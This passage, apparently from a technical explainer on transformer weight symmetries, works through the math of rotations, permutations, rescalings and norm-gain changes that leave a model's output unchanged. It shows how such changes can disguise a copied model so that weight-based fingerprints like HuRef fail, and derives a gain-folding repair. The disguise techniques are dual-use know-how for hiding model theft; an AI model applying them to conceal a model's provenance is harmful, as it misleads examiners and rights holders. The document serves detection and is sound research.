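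Most current models combine grouped queries with rotary positions. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) describes the combination as the two restrictions applied together. The rotary theorem of 2026 supports this. A grouped-query layer is an ordinary multi-head layer with some key and value heads repeated, so the theorem applies if its assumptions hold. If two such layers compute the same function, they are related by a reordering and by matrices C and B for each head. Because both layers repeat keys and values within each group, the query heads in a group must share one C and one B at full rank. The only exception would be two groups whose keys span exactly the same subspace, which random training practically never produces.

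Nguyen and Montúfar also study how training interacts with this freedom. In gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the matrix

```
Σ_i W_Q,iᵀ W_Q,i − W_Kᵀ W_K      (summed over the query heads in a group)
```

keeps its starting value. A C that stretches the coordinates can make this matrix very large, while a rotation only turns it. So an unusually large imbalance between queries and keys might indicate that someone has tampered with the file. This would be weak evidence, though, because in their test with a language model the balance held only approximately, and it deteriorated for some of the matrices during long training. A developer could also avoid leaving this trace by using rotations only.

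### How many free parameters are left?

An invertible d_h × d_h matrix has d_h² free entries. In Llama-2-7B, d_h is 128, so without rotary positions, the changes to each head's queries and keys that leave the output unchanged would have 16,384 free parameters. Rotary positions reduce this to 128 (64 angles and 64 scales). The corresponding changes to the value and output weights have 16,384 free parameters in either case. The total per head is therefore 32,768 without rotary positions and 16,512 with them.

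For all the heads in one layer, the counts are:

| Attention layer | Between W_Q and W_K | Between W_V and W_O |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, if it had no rotary positions | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Llama 2 70B (with grouped queries) | 1,024 | 131,072 |

Rotary positions thus remove almost half of the continuous freedom in a Llama-2-7B attention layer, and over 99 per cent of what remains is between W_V and W_O. Rescaling neurons adds another 11,008 free parameters per layer. The total over all 32 layers is 17,260,544, about a quarter of one per cent of the number of weights in the model. Varying these free parameters can still change nearly every entry of W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O, W_U and W_D.

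### Biases

Llama 2 has no biases, but some other models add a learned vector to the queries, keys and values. This removes none of the symmetries, because the biases can change along with the weights. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, write this out for rotations, and the general form without rotary positions is

```
b_Q → b_Q C      b_K → b_K C⁻ᵀ      b_V → b_V B      b_O → b_O
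```

With rotary positions, C must meet the same restriction as before. In a gated MLP, reordering the neurons also reorders their gate and up biases. Multiplying a neuron's up weights by c also multiplies its up bias by c and leaves the gate and down biases unchanged.

Without rotary positions, the key bias b_K adds freedom, because replacing it with any other vector leaves the output unchanged. For a given query, b_K adds the same amount to every score, namely its inner product with the query, and adding a constant to every score does not change the softmax. Rotary positions remove this freedom because they make the amount added depend on the distance between tokens.

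A head's attention shares sum to one, so its value bias b_V adds the same vector b_V W_O to the block's output for every token. If the block also has an output bias, we can move any part of that vector from one bias to the other without changing the output. This holds with or without rotary positions.

In their experiments, Tran and colleagues attached each bias to its weight matrix as an extra row. This shows that the old symmetries still hold with biases, but not that the list is complete. For example, the list omits the key bias, which can change freely without affecting the output. The theorem doesn't rule out such additions because it requires equal outputs for every possible input, while the input to the extra row is always one.

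### Normalised queries and keys

Some newer models apply an RMSNorm to each head's queries and keys before the position rotation. The query q becomes

```
(q / RMS(q)) ⊙ g_Q
```

with a gain vector g_Q of width d_h, and the key becomes the same with its own gain g_K. None of the completeness theorems above covers this case, but we can work out the main effects.

One of them is a gain in freedom. Dividing by the RMS removes the length of q, so we can multiply a head's W_Q by any positive constant without adjusting W_K. The reverse is also true, and in a grouped-query layer each query head can have its own constant. (The equality is very slightly inexact in practice, because implementations add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.)

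RMS normalization rules out most choices of C. If C stretches some directions more than others, it changes RMS(q) by a factor that depends on the token, which no fixed parameter can compensate for. So C must be a rotation times a constant. The gain restricts the rotation further because it multiplies each coordinate separately.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves the corresponding result for the norms on the residual stream. If the gains distinguish each coordinate from every other, the only rotations compatible with them are reorderings combined with sign flips. The same reasoning applies to the normalised queries and keys, where rotary positions also prevent coordinates from moving to another pair. A rotary pair can still turn by any angle if its two gains are equal in size in both g_Q and g_K. Otherwise it can turn only by multiples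 of 90 degrees, and a turn of 90 or 270 degrees requires swapping the pair's two gains.

For a head with generic gains, a finite set of rotations and sign flips therefore replaces the 64 free angles. The 64 scales can still be moved between g_Q and g_K, but no longer between W_Q and W_K, where only the overall length of each slice remains free. The normalisation does not act on the values, so W_V can still be multiplied by any invertible matrix if W_O is multiplied by its inverse.

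## Which changes to the residual stream leave the output unchanged?

The changes inside a block preserve the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. A developer can also change the stream itself by replacing every value x with xR, for one fixed d × d matrix R. The rest of the network must then compensate for R. This alters numbers that block-level changes cannot, including all of E and W_out and the entries in each column of W_G.

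### One matrix for the whole network

Suppose a developer applies R to the output y of a single block and leaves everything else alone. The stream then becomes x + yR. Later matrices receive only this sum, so they cannot undo R for y without also disturbing x. If the stream and every block's output use the same R, the problem disappears:

```
xR + yR = (x + y)R
```

R must therefore act on the embedding and on every matrix that writes to the stream, and every matrix that reads from the stream must undo it. If R is orthogonal, its inverse is Rᵀ, and the new matrices are:

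| Matrix | Role | New matrix |
|---|---|---|
| E | writes the first value | E R |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | read | Rᵀ W_Q, Rᵀ W_K, Rᵀ W_V |
| W_O | writes | W_O R |
| W_G, W_U | read | Rᵀ W_G, Rᵀ W_U |
| W_D | writes | W_D R |
| W_out | reads | Rᵀ W_out |

If a block adds a bias b to the stream, b becomes bR. Biases inside a block, such as those on queries and keys, stay the same.

Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), in *ARO*, tested how much it matters that the matrices share the same rotation. They measured the largest change in next-token probabilities in an untrained transformer with about a million parameters. One shared rotation caused essentially no change, while a separate random rotation for each matrix changed the predictions significantly.

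### Why rotations pass through RMSNorm

Each reading matrix receives a normalised copy of the stream, so R also has to pass through RMSNorm. Suppose for now that the norm gain is all ones. Rotation preserves length, because R Rᵀ is the identity:

```
‖xR‖² = x R Rᵀ xᵀ = x xᵀ = ‖x‖²
```

So RMS(xR) = RMS(x), and

```
Norm(xR) = xR / RMS(xR) = (x / RMS(x)) R = Norm(x) R
```

The result still holds when implementations add a small constant ε to the mean square, because the divisor still depends only on the length of x. *GLF-Q* (2026), a paper on compressing vision transformers, gives the proof with ε included.

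In the rotated model, the embedding maps a token to xR instead of x. The attention block normalises this to Norm(x)R, and multiplying by RᵀW_Q gives Norm(x)W_Q, which is the original query. The keys and values are also unchanged, so rotary positions and grouped queries place no restriction on R. The block then writes yR where the original wrote y, and the stream becomes (x + y)R. The same happens in every MLP block. At the end, multiplying by RᵀW_out cancels the last R and gives the original scores.

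Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this theorem, which they call computational invariance, in *SliceGPT*. It applies to any orthogonal R and any transformer whose blocks are connected by RMSNorm without a gain. Their proof is written for a network that normalises the stream after each addition. Gong and colleagues write out the same result for the pre-norm arrangement that Llama uses.

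To make models smaller, Ashkboos and colleagues rotated the stream so that its least important directions lay in the last coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. Only the deletion changes the output. Because the important directions differ from block to block, they gave each block its own rotation. This required an extra matrix, R_ℓᵀ R_(ℓ+1), in the residual connection around each block, so that the stream and the block's output are in the same rotation when they are added. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, use the same construction on Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models. The existing weights cannot absorb the extra matrices, so a copy disguised with a different rotation for each block would have a visibly different architecture.

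### Could R be something other than a rotation?

The additions and matrix products would work with any invertible matrix M in place of R, but the norm rules most of them out. If a block's reading matrices together use every direction of the normalised vector, they can compensate for M only if

```
Norm(xM) = Norm(x) M′      for every x
```

with some fixed matrix M′. The vectors xM and xM′ must then point the same way for every x, which makes M′ a multiple of M. It follows that ‖xM‖ is a fixed multiple of ‖x‖, so M is a rotation times a constant.

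*DOTRESIZE* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2026) presents a way to extend the invariance to any invertible matrix T, but the new model differs from the old one by an ordinary rotation. The method factors T as QU, where Q is orthogonal and U is upper triangular, then applies Q before the norm and U T⁻¹ after it. Since T = QU, U T⁻¹ equals Qᵀ. The construction does matter when T isn't square, which is the case the paper uses to shrink the stream.

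*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that the stream can also be widened by replacing R with a rectangular matrix that preserves lengths. In row form, this is a d × d′ matrix O with d′ > d and O Oᵀ equal to the identity. Because RMSNorm then averages over more coordinates, the reading matrices become √(d/d′) OᵀW instead of RᵀW. A suspect model could therefore be a copy even if its stream is wider than the source's.

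### The norm gain gets in the way

Real models have gains that differ between coordinates. In a stream of width 2 with gain (2, 1), the gain turns the vector (3, 4) into (6, 4). We can leave out the division by the RMS because a rotation doesn't change the RMS.

Suppose we first rotate the vector (3, 4) with the quarter turn whose rows are (0, −1) and (1, 0). The vector becomes (4, −3), the gain turns that into (8, −3), and rotating back gives (3, 8). Without the rotation, the block would receive (6, 4). A neuron that adds the two coordinates would now get 11 instead of 10.

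Folding the gain into the weights before rotating fixes this. The neuron's weights change from (1, 1) to (2, 1), and the gain becomes (1, 1). The neuron still computes 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. After the quarter turn, the stream is (4, −3) and the weights are (1, −2), so the neuron computes 4·1 + (−3)·(−2) = 10.

In a full model, the developer folds each attention norm into W_Q, W_K and W_V, each MLP norm into W_G and W_U, and the last norm into W_out. These matrices can then all be rotated together. In *Privacy from Symmetry*, Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026) instead give each norm a single learned number as its gain. They want to let users send rotated text representations to a server that cannot read them. Their change to the architecture requires fine-tuning, but folding does not.

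Folding works because a reading matrix follows the norm and can absorb its gain. Some architectures also put a norm after a block, just before the addition to the stream. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that a general rotation does not preserve the output there, because no matrix follows the gain before the addition to absorb it.

### What survives if the gains stay in place

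A developer may want to rotate the stream without folding. Write diag(g) for the diagonal matrix with the gain's entries on its diagonal. The rotated model needs the norm to produce the old result multiplied by R:

```
x diag(g) R = (xR) (Rᵀ diag(g) R)
```

So Rᵀ diag(g) R must replace diag(g). A model file stores only d numbers for each gain, so this matrix must be diagonal too. For the quarter turn and the gain (2, 1), it is diagonal, with entries 1 and 2, so the example above would have worked without folding if we had also swapped the two gains. For a 45-degree turn and the same gain, the matrix has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so no gain vector can represent it.

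The quarter turn is a signed permutation, a matrix that reorders the coordinates and flips the signs of some of them. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are always allowed in an RMSNorm transformer, and that under one condition no other rotation is allowed. Each gain moves with its coordinate but keeps its sign. There are 2^d · d! signed permutations of d coordinates, which for d = 4,096 is a number with more than 14,000 digits.

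If every pair of coordinates has different gains in at least one of the stream's norms, the orthogonal matrix R can only permute coordinates and flip their signs. Rᵀ diag(g) R must be diagonal for every norm's gain vector g, so each column of R must be an eigenvector of every diag(g). When every pair of coordinates differs in some norm, the only shared eigenvectors lie along single coordinates, so each column of R has one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1. If several coordinates have the same gains as each other in every norm, R can also rotate them among themselves.

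Sweeney checked the condition on five public models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM2-360M, and TinyLlama-1.1B. Up to 345 coordinates were tied within a single norm, but no model had two coordinates that were tied in every norm.

A second assumption matters more for detecting copies. The theorem requires the norm's output, gain included, to rotate by exactly R. As Sweeney notes, a developer who folds the gains breaks this requirement and can then use any rotation. The theorem therefore identifies which rotations preserve the meaning of individual coordinates, but it doesn't limit how a developer can change a file. The exception is a norm placed after a block, where the gains can't be folded. Signed permutations still work in that case, but a general rotation works only if the coordinates it mixes have equal gains.

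### LayerNorm models

In older transformers such as GPT-2, LayerNorm's mean subtraction restricts R further. Reordering the coordinates does not change their mean, but flipping some of their signs generally does. For example, (3, 4) has mean 3.5 and (3, −4) has mean −0.5. Flipping every sign is still allowed, because it also flips the mean's sign.

Sweeney finds that, among signed permutations, LayerNorm allows only those that flip the sign of every coordinate or of none. If the signs flip, the offset that LayerNorm adds after its gain must change sign too. This part of the theorem is narrower than the part on RMSNorm because it does not rule out other rotations.

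The numerical tests agree with the theorem. Sweeney applied permitted changes to seven models, and no output score moved by more than 0.00013, but giving GPT-2's coordinates independent signs moved the scores by up to 105.8. Gong and colleagues found only a very small change when they replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm in their shared-rotation test. The GPT-2 result is more informative about trained models, because Gong and colleagues used an untrained model, whose gains were presumably still at one and whose mean was probably only a small part of the stream.

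A LayerNorm model can nevertheless gain the full freedom of rotation, because a developer can rewrite it as an RMSNorm model. Let **1** be the row vector of d ones, and let

```
M = I − 1ᵀ1 / d
```

Multiplying a row vector by M subtracts its mean from every coordinate. What remains of LayerNorm is division by the standard deviation, and that is the RMS of the centred vector. With gain g and offset β,

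```
LayerNorm(x) = RMSNorm(xM) ⊙ g + β
```

where the RMSNorm has no gain. Ashkboos and colleagues use this identity to convert a model in a few steps:

1. Multiply E, every W_O and every W_D by M on the right, along with any biases that write to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero, and the norms no longer need to subtract anything.
2. Fold each gain into the matrices that read the normalised vector.
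3. Move each offset into the biases of those matrices. A matrix W gains the bias βW, calculated with W as it was before step 2.
4. Replace LayerNorm with gain-free RMSNorm.

After the conversion from LayerNorm to RMSNorm, the output is the same and any rotation R of the residual stream is a symmetry. The new file must be run with RMSNorm, because a rotation generally gives the stream a nonzero mean, which LayerNorm would subtract. A developer who wants to keep LayerNorm can fold the gains and offsets and use only rotations that send the all-ones vector **1** to itself or to −**1**, since these commute with the mean-subtraction matrix M. For a stream of width d = 4,096, this restriction removes only 4,095 free parameters.

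LayerNorm models also have a symmetry that RMSNorm models lack. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* points out that every LayerNorm discards the component of the stream along **1**. We can therefore add any multiple of **1** to any row of E, W_O or W_D without changing the output.

### Choosing new gains

Folding sets all the gains to one, but a developer can instead choose any vector g′ with no zero entries. Replacing g by g′ in one norm, and each matrix W that multiplies the norm's output by diag(g′)⁻¹ diag(g) W, leaves the model's output unchanged. Wang's gain-rescaling test used this freedom.

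The developer can choose each norm's gains separately, because they act only on the normalised copy that a single block reads and leave the stream and the other blocks unchanged. In Llama-2-7B, the developer can choose all 266,240 gain entries freely, as long as none is zero. Changing the gains also changes some fingerprints based on products of weights, such as those of *HuRef*.

New gains combine with a rotation in one formula for the reading matrices:

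```
g → g′      W → diag(g′)⁻¹ Rᵀ diag(g) W
```

An examiner might suspect folding if every gain in a file were one. With this formula, the developer can rotate the stream and still store gains of ordinary size, or even keep the source's own gains by setting g′ = g.

### The scale of the stream

Multiplying E and every W_O and W_D by the same positive constant c multiplies the whole stream by c. Each norm cancels c, so the reading matrices can stay the same. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* describes this as RMSNorm removing the scalar but preserving the rotation. The ε in each norm makes this cancellation slightly inexact, but multiplying ε by c² as well makes it exact.

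Like R, the constant c must be the same throughout the network, because scaling only one block's output would change that block's share of the sum. The scale therefore adds only one free parameter.

Nobody appears to have proved that rotations, new gains and scaling, together with the changes inside blocks, are the only changes that leave a transformer's output unchanged. Tran and colleagues noted in 2024 that normalisation adds further scalings and sign flips, and left the complete list for a transformer block to future work.

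### Tied embeddings

Llama-2-7B stores E and W_out separately. Some models save space by using one matrix for both, so that W_out = Eᵀ. Rotating the stream keeps them equal, because

```
Rᵀ Eᵀ = (E R)ᵀ
```

However, to rotate the stream freely, the developer would have to fold the last norm gain g into W_out, which would then be diag(g)Eᵀ and no longer equal Eᵀ. To keep W_out tied to E, g must stay in its norm, so the condition from the signed-permutation theorem applies again. If E has full rank and the entries of g all differ, only signed permutations of the stream preserve the output. If some entries are equal, R can also rotate coordinates with equal gains among themselves.

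The same tie between E and W_out fixes the last gain almost completely. A signed permutation can reorder the gain's entries along with the coordinates. The gain can also absorb a change in overall scale. If E is multiplied by c, so is W_out, and dividing the gain by c keeps the scores the same. The gain cannot otherwise change, because there is no separate output matrix that could be adjusted to compensate.

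These limits apply only while the file keeps its format. The developer can store W_out as a separate matrix and then fold and rotate as before. For a model with Llama-2-7B's vocabulary and width, this adds about 131 million numbers (32,000 × 4,096) to the file. An examiner would notice the change, but untying the embeddings is not in itself evidence of copying.

### How much freedom the stream adds

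A d × d matrix has d² entries. Requiring R Rᵀ to be the identity imposes d(d + 1)/2 independent equations, one for each pair of rows and one for each row's length. This leaves

```
d² − d(d + 1)/2 = d(d − 1)/2
```

free parameters, which for d = 4,096 is 8,386,560. For Llama-2-7B, the continuous freedom found so far is:

| Change | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Changes inside the blocks, all 32 layers | 17,260,544 |
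| Rotation of the stream | 8,386,560 |
| New norm gains | 266,240 |
| Scale of the stream | 1 |
| Total | 25,913,345 |

The total is about 0.4 per cent of the number of weights. The rotation has fewer than half as many parameters as the changes inside the blocks, but it affects every weight matrix in the file. If a matrix has singular values of similar size, the cosine similarity between the original and a randomly rotated version is zero on average, with a typical magnitude of 1/d, or about 0.0002. The typical magnitude is larger if the singular values are very unequal.

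Multiplying every weight matrix by R takes about 28 trillion multiplications, which a current graphics processor can do in seconds. Signed permutations take even less computation and cause no rounding in the weights. After a general rotation, saving the file rounds every weight again, which slightly changes the outputs.

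## How do products of weight matrices cancel these changes?

In the two-neuron example, reordering the file (3, −1, 1, 2) into (−1, 3, 2, 1) lowered its cosine with the original to −0.13. Suppose we instead multiply each neuron's incoming weight by its outgoing weight and add the products. The original file gives 3·1 + (−1)·2 = 1, and the reordered file gives (−1)·2 + 3·1 = 1. The order doesn't matter because each neuron's two weights move together.

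In a full block with incoming weights W_1 and outgoing weights W_2, this sum becomes the matrix product W_1 W_2, and a reordering P of the neurons cancels:

```
(W_1 P)(Pᵀ W_2) = W_1 (P Pᵀ) W_2 = W_1 W_2
```

The product discards information. A single neuron with both weights equal to 1 also gives a product of 1, although it computes σ(x), a different function. But in a model as wide as Llama-2-7B, W_1 W_2 has 16.8 million entries, and an unrelated model has practically no chance of matching them.

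### HuRef's three terms

Zeng and colleagues built *HuRef* on three products of this kind, which they compute for each layer they use:

```
M_a = X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ
M_b = X W_V W_O Xᵀ
M_f = X W_1 W_2 Xᵀ
```

The rows of X are the embeddings of K chosen tokens, so X is K × d and each term is K × K. W_1 and W_2 are the two matrices of an MLP without a gate.

Each entry of a term corresponds to a pair of tokens. If the embeddings entered the layer directly, with no norm or position rotation, entry (i, j) of M_a would be the inner product of token i's query and token j's key, summed over the heads. Entry (i, j) of M_b is the inner product of token j's embedding with the output a head computes from token i's embedding, again summed over the heads. Entry (i, j) of M_f is the same kind of inner product, with the output coming from the MLP with σ removed. These entries can be invariant even though the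 model never computes them.

Including the embeddings in the product cancels changes to the residual stream. W_V W_O already cancels the matrix B that a developer can insert between the two, but reordering the stream with a permutation P turns it into Pᵀ W_V W_O P. The same reordering turns the embeddings X into XP, so multiplying by them on both sides removes P.

With C and B for the changes inside a head, and P_m for a reordering of the m neurons, the three cancellations are:

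```
M_a′ = (X P)(Pᵀ W_Q C)(Pᵀ W_K C⁻ᵀ)ᵀ (X P)ᵀ
     = X (P Pᵀ) W_Q (C C⁻¹) W_Kᵀ (P Pᵀ) Xᵀ
     = M_a

M_b′ = (X P)(Pᵀ W_V B)(B⁻¹ W_O P)(X P)ᵀ
     = X (P Pᵀ) W_V (B B⁻¹) W_O (P Pᵀ) Xᵀ
     = M_b

M_f′ = (X P)(Pᵀ W_1 P_m)(P_mᵀ W_2 P)(X P)ᵀ
     = X (P Pᵀ) W_1 (P_m P_mᵀ) W_2 (P Pᵀ) Xᵀ
     = M_f
```

Every bracketed pair is the identity. (Anyone implementing this should note that Zeng and colleagues print C⁻¹ instead of C⁻ᵀ for W_K where they introduce the change. C would then cancel only if it were symmetric. Their combined formula has the correct version.)

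The formulas are for a single head. In a model that stores its heads side by side, W_Q W_Kᵀ is the sum of each head's product, so reordering the heads does not affect it. With grouped queries, W_Q is wider than W_K, so the examiner first has to repeat each key head and each value head once for every query head in its group. The shared C and B then cancel as before.

Rotary position embeddings limit which matrices C a developer can use without changing the function the model computes, but M_a cancels every invertible C. A model altered with a C outside this limit therefore has the same M_a as the original, even though it computes a different function. This does little harm in practice, because a developer has no reason to disguise a copy in a way that breaks it.

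### Which tokens go into X

Using the whole vocabulary would cause two problems. With 32,000 tokens, one term would have about a billion entries. Developers also often add tokens when they adapt a model to a new language, and the terms of the two models would then differ in size. A fixed list of tokens would not work either, because some models may lack some of them. Zeng and colleagues therefore choose the tokens by a procedure:

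1. Take a large standard collection of text.
2. Split it into tokens with the model's own vocabulary, and sort the tokens by frequency.
3. Drop every token that never occurs.
4. Keep the K least frequent of the remaining tokens.

The third step removes tokens that a developer has added, as long as no text in the collection uses them. The fourth step limits the effect of further training. When the input embeddings are separate from the output matrix, a token's row of E receives a gradient only if the token occurs in the training text, so the rows of rare tokens move least.

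In the first version of the paper, from December 2023, Zeng and colleagues set K to 4,096 and take terms from only the last two layers. Each term then has 16.8 million entries whatever the model's width, which makes it possible to compare models of different sizes. The two layers give six matrices, or about 100 million numbers per model.

This choice has two weaknesses. If two models have different vocabularies, row i of X can stand for a different token in each. A low score then partly reflects the mismatch in tokens and is weaker evidence of independent training. The procedure is also public, so a developer could overwrite the embeddings of the rare tokens with little effect on ordinary use. This would not be a symmetry, because the output would change on text containing those tokens, but it would be easy to do. An examiner could guard against it by repeating the comparison with a random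 sample of common tokens.

The version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 has the same three terms and four steps, but its derivation of the terms no longer gives a number for K. It revises the raw cosines between whole weight files but not the cosines between terms. It also keeps the terms private, and a developer would publish only an image generated from them, with a cryptographic proof that the image is genuine.

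One reason for the secrecy is that the terms reveal facts about the model. Zeng and colleagues point out in their conference slides that the rank of a term reveals the width of the residual stream. With K = 4,096, this works only for models narrower than 4,096, since a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix cannot have a higher rank. None of this affects an examiner who has both weight files.

The terms work well on models that nobody has deliberately disguised. In a comparison in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), HuRef picked the right base model for all 48 derived models. One drawback of multiplying matrices is that each factor contributes its own drift. This may be why Chinese-LLaMA has a cosine similarity of only 0.936 with LLaMA on the terms, compared with 0.997 on the raw weights.

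### The changes that HuRef leaves out

Zeng and colleagues claim that their combined formula covers every change that preserves both the architecture and the output. This claim, repeated in the published version, is wrong. They derived their list of changes from equations for attention and the MLP that leave out normalisation and residual connections for brevity. The list therefore has no rotations of the stream other than reorderings, no rescaling of neurons, and no changes to the norm gains.

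In the setting that the paper describes, the terms remain invariant despite the first two omissions. The cancellation uses only P Pᵀ = I. Every rotation R satisfies the same identity, so it also cancels if the norm gains are all ones. In an MLP without a gate, the constants that rescale a neuron also cancel in the product W_1 W_2.

The main gap in the three terms is that they leave out the norm gains, which are part of what each block computes. A developer can therefore move factors between a gain and the matrices after it, changing the terms without changing the output.

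### The counterexample from Stanford

Zhu and colleagues used this gap. They rotated the residual stream and gave every norm new gains, then computed the three terms for Llama-2-7B and several other models. The next table gives the cosine similarities to the original Llama-2-7B. Vicuna and Nous-Hermes are chat models fine-tuned from it.

| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | M_a | M_b | M_f |
|---|---|---|---|
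| Vicuna | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| Nous-Hermes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LLaMA-7B (independent) | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| AmberChat (independent) | 0.129 | −0.009 | 0.020 |
| OpenLLaMA (independent) | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Llama-2-7B, disguised | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
| Vicuna, disguised | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Nous-Hermes, disguised | 0.033 | 0.072 | 0.106 |

The disguise lowers scores of 0.99 to 1.00 to between 0.03 and 0.16, while the independent models score between −0.01 and 0.13. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the terms hardly distinguish related from unrelated models any more. (Their own test, which first matches up the neurons of the two models, still recognised all three disguised copies.)

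That conclusion is clearly right for M_a, where the two ranges overlap. But on M_b and M_f, all three disguised copies score higher than all three independent models, and a threshold of 0.05 would classify all six correctly. Relying on such a threshold would be unwise, because it is based on only six models and the disguised copies' scores depend on gains that the developer chooses.

We can see why the scores fall from the list of transformed matrices that Zhu and colleagues give. In row-vector form, with R for the rotation, g for the old gain and g′ for the new one, it contains these changes:

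```
X                        →  X R
W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_G, W_U  →  diag(g′)⁻¹ Rᵀ diag(g) W
W_O, W_D                 →  W R
```

Only the matrices that read from the stream carry a gain. Substituting them into the terms leaves a d × d matrix F that nothing cancels:

```
F = R diag(g′)⁻¹ Rᵀ diag(g)

M_a′ = X F W_Q W_Kᵀ Fᵀ Xᵀ
M_b′ = X F W_V W_O Xᵀ
M_f′ = X F W_1 W_2 Xᵀ
```

F contains the gains of the norm before attention in M_a and M_b, and those of the norm before the MLP in M_f. It appears twice in M_a because W_Q and W_K both read from the stream. It appears only once in M_b and M_f, which may be why these two terms kept a little more of the original similarity.

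Zhu and colleagues' formula for M_b doesn't match their own list because it also applies a gain to W_O, and their formula for M_f does the same to the down projection. The list is right, because both matrices write to the stream and no gain follows them in Llama 2. The terms fail whether one follows the list or the formulas.

The list also includes rotating each layer's queries and keys by any orthogonal matrix across the full width of the stream. This preserves the output under the accompanying proof's assumptions, which are a single attention head and no rotary positions. In Llama 2, most such rotations would mix heads or position pairs and change the output. The counterexample works without them, since they cancel in W_Q W_Kᵀ anyway. The disguised fine-tunes in the experiment apparently did preserve the output, since their output divergence from Llama-2-7B matched that of the undisguised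 ones to three decimals.

### Are new gains enough without a rotation?

The new gains are enough to break the terms, even without the rotation. If R is the identity, F becomes diag(g′)⁻¹ diag(g), which differs from the identity whenever the gains have changed. Zhu and colleagues state this result for the rotation and the new gains together.

A small example has a stream of width 2, a gain of (2, 1), and two tokens with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). One head of width 1 has query weights (1, 1) and key weights (1, 2). X is then the identity, and both rows of M_a are (1, 2).

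Now change the gain to (−2, 1) and flip the sign of the first query weight and the first key weight. The weights become (−1, 1) and (−1, 2), and every query and key stays the same. But M_a now has the rows (1, −2) and (−1, 2), and its cosine with the old M_a is

```
(1·1 + 2·(−2) + 1·(−1) + 2·2) / 10 = 0
```

A single sign change has made an exact copy look unrelated.

A rotation without new gains has no such effect. If the gains are all ones before and after, F = R Rᵀ, which is the identity. If the developer folds the old gains and then rotates, F = diag(g), which doesn't depend on the rotation. Every signed permutation of the stream in which the gains move with their coordinates also leaves the terms unchanged, because F is then the identity. These permutations include the reorderings that HuRef considers.

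How far the scores fall depends on the new gains. If the embeddings point evenly in all directions and the entries of each weight product are similar in size, all three cosines drop to about zero when the developer flips the signs of a random half of the gains. Under the same assumptions, Wang's gentler test, which multiplied the gains by random constants between 0.5 and 2, would leave the cosines for M_b and M_f at about 0.92 and the cosine for M_a at about 0.85. These values are far above those of independent models, so the examiner would still recognise the copy.

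These figures are rough because real embeddings are less regular than this, but they suggest that the new gains in the Stanford experiment had mixed signs or varied enormously in size. The experiment's only stated condition allows this, since it requires only that the gains be nonzero. Such gains may attract an examiner's attention because training starts every gain at one. But unusual gains don't prove anything about where a model came from, and the examiner can remove their effect completely.

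### Folding the gains first

The repair described here is a derivation from the formulas above and not a published method. Before multiplying anything, the examiner folds each file's own gains into the matrices that read the normalised vector:

```
V_Q = diag(g) W_Q      V_K = diag(g) W_K      V_V = diag(g) W_V
```

In a disguised file, the examiner uses the gains stored in that file, g′. The new gain then cancels:

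```
V_Q′ = diag(g′) · diag(g′)⁻¹ Rᵀ diag(g) W_Q = Rᵀ V_Q
```

V_K and V_V change in the same way. All that remains is the rotation, and the embeddings cancel it:

```
(X R)(Rᵀ V_Q)(Rᵀ V_K)ᵀ (X R)ᵀ = X V_Q V_Kᵀ Xᵀ
(X R)(Rᵀ V_V)(W_O R)(X R)ᵀ    = X V_V W_O Xᵀ
```

The matrices C and B inside the heads still cancel, because they act on the other side of W_Q, W_K and W_V. In the small example, folding gives query weights (2, 1) and key weights (2, 2) both before and after the sign change, so the folded term has rows (4, 4) and (2, 2) in both files.

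According to this derivation, the disguised Nous-Hermes would get the same score against Llama-2-7B as the undisguised one, apart from rounding. The derivation does not give that score, because the table contains only unfolded terms. The score is probably close to 1, since fine-tuning would have to change the gains a lot to lower it.

Rescaling the stream by c multiplies the first term by c² and the second by c³. Neither factor changes the cosine as long as the examiner compares each term separately. If all the terms went into one vector, the unequal factors would change its direction.

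The examiner can also use the folded terms to recognise a copy with a wider stream. If a matrix O widens the stream without changing lengths, then O Oᵀ = I, so O cancels just as R does and leaves only a constant factor. The terms remain K × K, so the examiner can compare the two files directly.

Models with LayerNorm need one more step. The examiner subtracts the mean from every row of X and W_O before multiplying. With M for the mean-subtraction matrix, the second term becomes

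```
X M diag(g) W_V W_O M Xᵀ
```

Including M in the product removes any multiples of the all-ones vector that a developer can add to the rows of E or W_O. The product with M for a LayerNorm model also equals the product without M for a copy that a developer has converted to RMSNorm and rotated.

The cancellation fails for M_a in models that normalise their queries and keys, because a developer can then rescale each head's W_Q separately without changing the model's output. M_a sums over all the heads, so this rescaling changes each head's contribution to the sum. Folding the stream's gains does not correct for this. M_b is unaffected because the values are not normalised.

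Folding is routine for other purposes, but no published paper appears to have used or tested the folded terms as a fingerprint. A first test would need only the eight models in the table above and one extra multiplication per matrix.

### Which pair of MLP matrices?

HuRef's third term is defined for an MLP with two matrices, but a gated MLP has three. Zeng and colleagues do not say which two they multiply for models such as LLaMA. Zhu and colleagues infer from the experiments that they are the gate and down matrices.

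The choice matters because of the scaling freedom in a gated block. With P for a reordering of the neurons and D for the diagonal matrix of their scales, the two candidate products change as follows:

```
W_U W_D  →  W_U P D D⁻¹ Pᵀ W_D  =  W_U W_D
W_G W_D  →  W_G P D⁻¹ Pᵀ W_D
```

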